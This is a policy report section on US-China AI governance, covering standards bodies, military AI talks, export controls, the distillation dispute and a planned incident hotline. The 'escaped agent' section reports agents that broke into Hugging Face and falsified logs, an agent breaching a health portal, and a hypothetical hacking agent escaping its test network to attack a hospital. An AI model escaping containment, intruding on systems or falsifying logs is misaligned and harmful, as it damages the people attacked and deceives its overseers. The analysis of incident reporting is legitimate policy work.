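Other countries formed a smaller group before China did. SESEC compares WAICO with the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI, whose members are mostly richer countries. Governments outside the partnership might reasonably see WAICO as a counterpart to it.

In the account of the Shanghai conference he wrote with colleagues, Graylin concludes that the first reading is right about China's intent and the second about what WAICO will do. He advises Western governments to take part in WAICO as observers and help with technical work instead of boycotting it. This seems sensible while WAICO mainly offers courses and equipment. The rivalry would become more serious if WAICO wrote its own technical standards instead of supporting those of existing bodies.

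WAICO's membership limits its usefulness for frontier safety more than the rivalry does. China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. If WAICO adopted rules for such models, they would apply almost entirely to Chinese developers, whom Beijing can already regulate on its own.

### Military AI

The UN dialogue leaves out military uses, because governments prefer to discuss those in separate security forums. China's record there is more reserved.

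In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under China's very narrow definition, such a weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human control throughout its mission, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn and extend its functions in ways humans did not expect.

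Almost no military would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that selected and attacked people by itself but had an off switch would fall outside China's definition. In 2022 China refined its position, proposing to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined in much the same way, and to regulate "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control. This leaves room for a treaty, but how much the treaty would achieve depends on which weapons it prohibits. Campaigners and many smaller states want to prohibit any weapon that targets people without meaningful human control, which would include the drone.

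China has also avoided committing itself in votes. In December 2023, it abstained on a General Assembly resolution, supported by 152 states, that asked the secretary-general to report on autonomous weapons. The expert group now drafting an instrument on these weapons will be a better test of whether China will commit itself. The group works by consensus, so China, Russia or the United States could block the result alone.

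A separate series of conferences deals with responsible military use of AI more broadly, including in intelligence and command systems. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a short call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which included human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and both China and the United States declined.

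None of those documents was binding. As with the civilian declarations, China signed the most general one but not the more detailed ones that followed. The United States also moved away from supporting the texts between 2024 and 2026, so neither of the two strongest military powers now supports the conferences' latest one.

### How technical standards are made

Standards bodies offer China a less visible kind of influence. Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), told Stokel-Walker that consensus has become much harder to reach in a fragmented world (*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). Engineers can still sometimes agree on a test method when their governments cannot agree on a treaty.

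The joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC works through national standards bodies. One of them proposes a project, the other members vote on whether to start it, and several must agree to send experts. The experts write a draft and revise it after rounds of comments. The draft passes the main vote if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 participating countries vote, eight votes against are enough to block it.

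Each country has one vote, so China cannot pass a standard alone. It gains influence before the vote by proposing projects and supplying the people who chair the groups and edit the drafts. Writing the first version of a definition gives an editor an advantage over delegates who object to it later.

Companies can take part directly in the work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and submit proposals. The ITU adopts many technical standards, which it calls recommendations, without a formal vote. Once a study group agrees on a draft, members have four weeks to comment, and the ITU adopts the draft if nobody raises a substantial objection. This process favours those who participate.

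Chinese organisations turn up to ITU meetings. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's security study group, complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of his Chinese colleagues, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves."

#### China's share of the posts

Chinese nationals have held the top positions at the ITU, which Zhao Houlin led from 2015 to 2022, and at ISO and the IEC, where they have served as president. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, now leads the ITU. At the start of this decade, China ran about a tenth of the secretariats of ISO's technical committees, fewer than Germany or the United States. That share covers every industry, so it is a poor guide to China's role in AI standards. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has had an American secretariat since it began in 2017.

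China's position is stronger in some of the ITU's newer work. In July 2026 the ITU set up a focus group on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). Its leaders are Chinese, and its next meeting will be in Hangzhou. A second new group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, has broader support, including from Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but cannot adopt them.

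Holding many posts and submitting many proposals doesn't guarantee success, because other members can reject a proposal or change it beyond recognition. CSIS says China's heavy investment in standards has had mixed results.

#### A standard for testing models

The ITU adopted recommendation F.748.44 in March 2025. Its backers call it the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. A common standard would help buyers in other countries compare results from Chinese and American suppliers.

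The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, leads the effort to turn this into a working international system. In Geneva it launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their tests and evaluation tools. Li Lecheng, then China's industry minister, told a session there that "AI for good" should be part of every stage of standards development.

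A shared benchmark could be useful for safety. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But someone has to decide what the tests measure. Chinese engineers might include political content in a safety score, as their government's own assessments do, while Americans might give more weight to whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Two laboratories could use the same test procedure and still disagree about which model was safe.

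#### From voluntary standard to requirement

A government can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a regulation, or it can require the standard in procurement. Suppose a health ministry invites bids for a medical chatbot and accepts only models with test results in the format of F.748.44. Every bidder then has to run those tests, and a developer that helped write them will find this easier than one that has never seen them. Metzger similarly said that international standards give a company credibility and access to markets.

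Equipment exports can have the same effect. Basu notes that China has long spread its technical standards by building networks and other infrastructure abroad. Once a country has bought a system, later purchases have to work with it, whatever the country's regulators decide.

Trade law adds pressure on governments to follow international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that writes a technical regulation must generally base it on any relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. A regulation that follows the standard is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

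The agreement covers goods, so its rules would apply more clearly to a robot than to a chatbot offered over the internet. If the embodied AI group's work leads to an international standard for robots, a country that wants different safety requirements might have to justify them to its trading partners, even if it sent nobody to the meetings in Hangzhou.

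## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should hold talks on AI, and that each government should be able to warn the other of a serious incident. None of these agreements is binding. The nuclear statement is the only written one that rules anything out. Neither government has published the details that a channel for incident warnings would need to work.

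### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reports that both sides called the meeting "constructive" but gave different accounts of it. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and had argued for the UN as the main channel of governance.

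The meeting seems to have gone worse than the public statements suggested. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four attendees said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at the Brookings Institution, puts more blame on poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

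The choice of delegates may have contributed. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Because that department manages relations with Washington, it was likely to treat AI as one more part of them.

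The Geneva talks had no second round. The channel lapsed when the American administration changed, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the delegation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks, given how fast the technology was moving.

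The one substantive result of that period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and six months before the Lima meeting an American official had publicly asked China to match it.

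The commitment covers only the decision to launch, which a human must make. AI may still analyse the radar and satellite data used to warn a president of an attack. A president with ten minutes to react to a false warning from an AI system would still control the decision in the Lima statement's sense. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and recommends that the two countries look for red lines they can both accept.

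### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Official talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to the news agency AFP. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the dialogue to produce a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release because hackers might exploit it.

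The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to UDN's *陸商務部：中美第8輪經貿磋商達成多項共識 就AI議題首次對話*.

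This arrangement has an advantage over Geneva, because the trade negotiators meet often and have the presidents' attention. But it puts economic officials in charge of a technical subject. It also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, and the current tariff truce lasts only until January 2027.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Each government afterwards published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. The American column below comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese column from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

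| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | "Super intelligence (SI)" | Artificial intelligence |
| **Purpose of the dialogue** | "To exchange views on risks and benefits" | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next round** | "By November 2026" | In November |
| **Incident channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not mention this. China's foreign ministry told reporters who asked that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry continued to use its own wording.

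The difference in wording may be only a courtesy to Trump, who likes the phrase "super intelligence," but it could matter once officials start drafting rules for the channel. If the phrase covers only the most advanced systems, Beijing would count an attack by a cheap, fairly ordinary agent as an AI incident, while Washington would not.

Neither text commits the two countries to do more than talk and set up the channel. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

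China's account also included a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter as much for AI as the dialogue does, because soldiers may be the first to respond if an AI accident looks like an attack.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the new American chip rules. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026).

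The next day Bessent was more definite. He said on television that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Both governments included the Lima commitment in their accounts, so each can quote the other's words back to it, whereas the only description of the Shenzhen agreement comes from one American official.

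Bessent's description also varied, from "any military decisions" at first to "major military actions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the start of a campaign. Being "involved" is also weaker than the "control" in the Lima statement, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is involved in each decision without necessarily controlling it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

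Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he repeated his view that "whoever wins SI wins", Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist quoted in that article, concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological lead.

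The leaders' meeting was separate from the official talks promised for November. On 21 November UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed those talks for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether the talks took place, who attended or what they produced. Bessent had expected exchanges on testing models and on keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

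Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have tariff cuts and the trade truce to settle there, but it is unclear whether they plan anything on AI. Any AI agreement in Miami would probably be between their two countries, because the United States has asked the G20 as a group not to govern AI.

### How the incident channel would work

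A warning system needs a definition of what to report, people to send and receive the reports, and some understanding of what happens after a report, but none of these is public. Bessent has said only that either government should be able to notify the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models.

The threshold for an alert is the hardest part to settle. Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, Stan reports. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who co-wrote the Shanghai conference account, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed there, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

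Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning, possibly before anyone was hurt, while under Chan's the warning might come after the damage. But Triolo's would also produce more alerts, and from each one a rival would learn something about what the sender's models can do and where its laboratories are careless. A government that worries about secrecy will prefer Chan's higher threshold, while one that worries about surprise should want Triolo's lower one, at least for the other side's incidents.

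A government also has to learn of an AI incident before it can warn the other country. Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. China's planned AI law may include such a requirement, while the American testing arrangement is voluntary. Triolo also says each government would probably need technical staff dedicated to the channel, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

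Earlier crisis lines between the two countries give some reason to doubt that an AI incident hotline would work. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An article in China-US Focus calls an AI incident hotline "of questionable value" because of such problems. Other contacts have lasted longer, including the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren cite these talks in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* and conclude that such mechanisms survive if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

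### An escaped agent

An AI agent being tested for hacking skills at a laboratory in California could escape its isolated network, steal passwords, break into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and shut down its patient records. This scenario is hypothetical but plausible. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their actions. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal.

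The laboratory has to notice the attack first. If the agent has altered the logs, the hospital may discover the attack before the laboratory does, and it will see only an intrusion from American addresses. Chinese investigators would then have to consider whether it was an American intelligence operation, which is probably a more familiar explanation than an escaped test.

Once the laboratory knows about the escape, it has to tell Washington, but it has reason to hesitate because the admission could expose it to lawsuits and punishment. After the Hugging Face attack, Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible, not a swarm of agents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. Holding management responsible gives companies a strong reason to prevent accidents, but it could also discourage them from reporting one quickly unless the law protects or requires early reports.

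Washington must then decide whether to send a warning. Under Triolo's trigger, it should send one as soon as the agent enters the hospital's network, but under Chan's it should wait for serious harm, and by then the records are already down. The American proposal could be read either way, because it is unclear whether one hospital's records are a matter of national security.

The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. He Lifeng leads the dialogue for China, but the hospital needs network engineers, and officials who suspect an attack will want to hear from the security services. If the warning takes six hours to pass between ministries, the agent stays inside the network that much longer.

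Finally, Beijing has to believe the warning. A government that had attacked deliberately might also claim it was an accident. Washington could make its account more credible by sending the addresses the agent was using, a list of the stolen passwords and a way to recognise the agent's traffic. This would help the hospital remove the agent, but it might also reveal how the model finds weaknesses. Chan suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, though here the useful details may themselves be sensitive.

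An agreed procedure could shorten several of these steps. For example, the laboratory's country might have to stop the agent and send a first notice within an hour, then follow with a fuller report. The country under attack might agree to ask through the channel before retaliating. Even without such rules, the channel would let Beijing ask whether the agent was American instead of guessing.

The case is harder if the agent runs on an open-weight model. Suppose someone in a third country has downloaded a Chinese model, removed its safeguards and lost control of it. The Chinese developer may not know about the incident, so Beijing would have nothing to report. Bessent's description of a government warning about "its" models does not make clear whether this model would still count as China's.

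### Unofficial dialogues

Chinese and American scholars and former officials have discussed AI for longer than their governments have. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings "Track II". Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, including when official relations were poor. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says mutual interest, not trust, has kept it going.

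Participants in unofficial dialogues can explore an idea at length, which officials rarely have time to do, and learn what worries the other side before it becomes an official position. Governments can disown the result. Edelman says his Chinese counterparts share the American concern about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but he and Hass do not name a policy that came out of their dialogue. The Lima statement addresses the dialogue's subject, and the group had been meeting for about five years by then, but this is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced the statement.

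The Cold War offers a better-documented case. At the Pugwash conferences and related meetings in the 1960s, American scientists tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when President Johnson put it to him in 1967. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences, and historians partly credit the scientists' meetings for the Soviet change of mind.

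## Why do Washington and Beijing distrust each other's proposals?

Each government suspects that the other's safety proposals are a way to win the AI race, and each can point to evidence. Washington asks Beijing to cooperate on safety but restricts the chips that Chinese laboratories want. Beijing calls for open cooperation, but three American security agencies say Chinese companies copy American models on an industrial scale. This distrust makes a joint slowdown very hard to negotiate. It has been less of an obstacle to narrower agreements. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel a little over two weeks after the agencies published their accusations.

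### How the export controls work

Under US export controls, a company that wants to send a listed item to a listed country must apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which either weighs each case or starts from a presumption of refusal. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced controls on advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The "foreign direct product" rules also let BIS require licences for chips made abroad with American technology, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

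The first version of the export controls covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made chips for China with slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these, the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion and adopted "performance density", or computing power relative to the chip's size. It also added more chipmaking equipment to the controls and extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

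The Bureau of Industry and Security said these rules were meant to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gives that round the broader purpose of delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. Chinese officials emphasize this broader purpose because delaying a country's AI in general is hard to distinguish from containing the country.

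In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to tighten chip export controls with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers, but the Trump administration never enforced it. A year later BIS loosened the controls on chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now considers each application to export them to China instead of presuming that it will refuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under the conditions listed in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that nobody tied to a foreign military can use the chips, even remotely.

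Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. A company that rents a chip in Malaysia imports nothing, so rules on shipments to China don't stop it. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

The rule of 16 November 2026 covers renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main test. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China, or in another restricted country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score in these units is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations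 a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

The limit for Nvidia's newer chips is only about 330, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3 in 2024, nearly three times the limit for that chip. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in scattered places to answer customers' questions, but could not easily assemble enough for one large training run.

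The rule also applies to chips that have already arrived. If the owner of a Malaysian data centre with 5,000 H100s wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory, it needs an American licence, even though no chip moves. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. If a data centre refuses to tell its supplier who its customers are, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to the law firm Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten also stresses that this is a licence requirement, not a ban. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends largely on how many it approves.

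### Leverage or containment?

Supporters say the controls provide a safety margin by lengthening the American lead, and some evidence suggests they have done so. Chinese engineers told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the international leaders, and according to congressional projections, China will produce its first domestic equivalent of the H200 in 2028. Critics say the workarounds Chinese companies have developed will outlast the controls.

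The other argument is that the controls give Washington leverage, because it could offer to relax them in return for a Chinese commitment. This has worked outside AI safety. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The people Graylin met in Shanghai most often wanted Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists, and they thought access to TSMC's factories was more achievable than access to the most advanced lithography machines.

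But an export control is useful in bargaining only if the president can give it up, and Congress is trying to make that harder. In January 2026 the House passed a bill on remote access to American technology. An amendment to the annual defence bill would write tighter chip controls into law, and a president could not trade away a law as easily as a regulation.

The November rule may have been a response to domestic politics rather than a bargaining move. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, attributes it to the scandal around Jensen Huang. Huang, the industry's leading opponent of chip controls, had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his links to an alleged Chinese spy. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, similarly blamed domestic political pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing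 China’s access to AI chips*. If both men are right, Xi could not have prevented the rule by offering more on AI safety.

Beijing sees the controls as proof that American talk of safety serves to contain China. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calls the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern dealings between foreigners. The second term accurately describes the Malaysian case above. He also said the rule contradicted understandings between the two sides. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but asked for consultation in the same statement, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

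Chinese writers also object that Washington has started to restrict models as well as chips. In June 2026, the American government demanded that Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares the demand to Cold War tactics.

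Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes Beijing's question in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026): if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow negotiated arms treaties even though Western governments restricted sales of computers and other technology to the Soviet Union throughout. But those treaties left the two sides with roughly comparable arsenals, whereas an AI slowdown on top of chip controls would hold China in second place. The controls are therefore a much bigger obstacle to a slowdown than to a warning system or a ban on a particular use of AI.

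Trump and Xi still met three days after the November rule. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were warm in public but left the chip dispute unresolved. George Chen, a consultant she interviewed, expected the two sides to pick easier subjects, such as farm trade, to show results. The controls may therefore harm diplomacy mainly by pushing AI down the agenda.

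### Does a shortage of chips reduce safety testing?

The claim Graylin heard in Shanghai, that laboratories short of compute skimp on testing, is plausible. Testing an AI agent means running it through long tasks many times, and chips used for this cannot train the next model or serve paying customers.

Graylin supports the claim with interviews and gives no figures for how much testing any Chinese laboratory does or has skipped. A laboratory that treats safety mainly as compliance would probably use extra chips for training first. Plentiful compute also does not guarantee careful testing. OpenAI has far more compute than any Chinese laboratory, and its agents still escaped from tests in 2026. Comparing one laboratory's testing before and after it gained many chips would provide better evidence.

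If the claim is true, it supports providing more compute for testing, which is a smaller request than ending the controls. BIS could in principle license a Chinese laboratory to rent chips abroad for safety tests. BIS would then have to make sure that the laboratory did not use them for training, and Washington is unlikely to accept the laboratory's assurance alone.

### The distillation dispute

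On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The document they issued together, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is a security advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies write that these companies took billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, from at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI.

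American companies do not offer their models in China. The agencies say the accused companies got around the restrictions by sending requests through a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", and by buying premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

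The intelligence agencies' account is unusually detailed for a public document, but parts of it are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. Later versions of V3 might explain the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes a model whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have learned from it without evading any restriction. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, which American companies had been making for more than a year, but they suggest that the agencies combined evidence of varying quality.

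The agencies make a weaker claim about the Chinese government than about the companies. They write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered the campaigns.

American officials consider distillation a safety problem as well as a commercial one. In an April 2026 memo that ASIS International quotes, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote that distillers could deliberately strip the security protocols from the models they produce. A Chinese developer could then acquire some of an American model's dangerous skills without the safeguards its maker built to prevent misuse.

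Two Chinese ministries replied on 9 September. The foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, attributed China's AI to self-reliance and open cooperation and asked the United States to stop making "false allegations", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that she did not address any of the allegations against particular companies.

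The longer reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), which said the accusation had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American developers had distilled Chinese models. It called the geographic restrictions in American user agreements unfair and suspected Washington of wanting a monopoly. The ministry offered to discuss AI risks in the official dialogue, but promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

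The charge of double standards has some merit. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. American laboratories also face lawsuits over training data they did not license. But an American company that learns from an open-weight Chinese model uses something its developer gave away, while the companies in the advisory allegedly disguised their identities. Distillation itself is not obviously illegal, so the American case is strongest on the alleged evasion.

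This dispute makes pacing harder, because American companies will not want to slow down if they think competitors can cheaply copy what they have already built. It would also complicate joint testing. An American laboratory that suspects Alibaba of copying its models is unlikely to give Chinese evaluators close access to them. The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, so a Chinese researcher testing an American model in good faith might get misleading results. The governments still held the first session of the AI dialogue 12 days after the advisory.

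Sanctions would be a harder test. A proposal published in Just Security calls for escalating in phases, using tools that include the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist and new financial sanctions. If Washington adopted it, China's commerce ministry would have to decide whether to carry out its threat, and Beijing might find the dialogue one of the easier things to suspend.

### What Beijing said about slowing down

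Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Asked about the essay on 14 September, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In the published quotations, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, and his complaint could be only about Amodei's warnings about China.

The day before, a Global Times editorial had gone further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), it accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's AI development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. The editors objected to his whole plan for lengthening the American lead, including the ban on chip sales. They also argued that shutting China out would increase the risk that AI escapes control, so they did not dismiss that risk.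 None of the longer quotations in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* addresses whether China should slow down if the United States did.

The Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily. Its editorials are a good guide to what the party tolerates, but they are not government policy. Its article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts see no real conflict between Americans who want to slow down and Americans who want to race, and quotes them as saying that both groups want to contain China and preserve American dominance. An American proposal to slow down will meet this suspicion whoever makes it, unless it offers China something.

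David Sacks's statement that China had "already rejected" a slowdown therefore goes beyond what the foreign ministry said. So far, China has rejected a slowdown combined with measures to keep it behind. Its silence on a slowdown without such measures is not a sign of agreement, because Guo could have welcomed the idea while rejecting the controls, and Beijing has not proposed a limit on the pace of AI.

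### American opposition to global rules

President Trump is more explicit than Beijing in rejecting global regulation. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. He added that the United States would not allow it. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

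His main reason is that he believes whoever wins in AI wins, which is also why he dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September. Others in Washington share this view. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants to hold laboratories accountable for what they build but has also warned that nothing else will matter if China takes the lead.

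American distrust of Chinese proposals depends on beliefs about what China would do with a lead in AI. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies rather than coexistence (Chhabra, 2025). He cited China's "dual circulation" strategy, which he described as making China independent of foreign supplies and the rest of the world dependent on Chinese ones. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, holds that the two countries' aims for the world order fundamentally conflict and that AI is a means of gaining the power to shape that order. On this view, a Chinese safety proposal is most likely an attempt to gain time.

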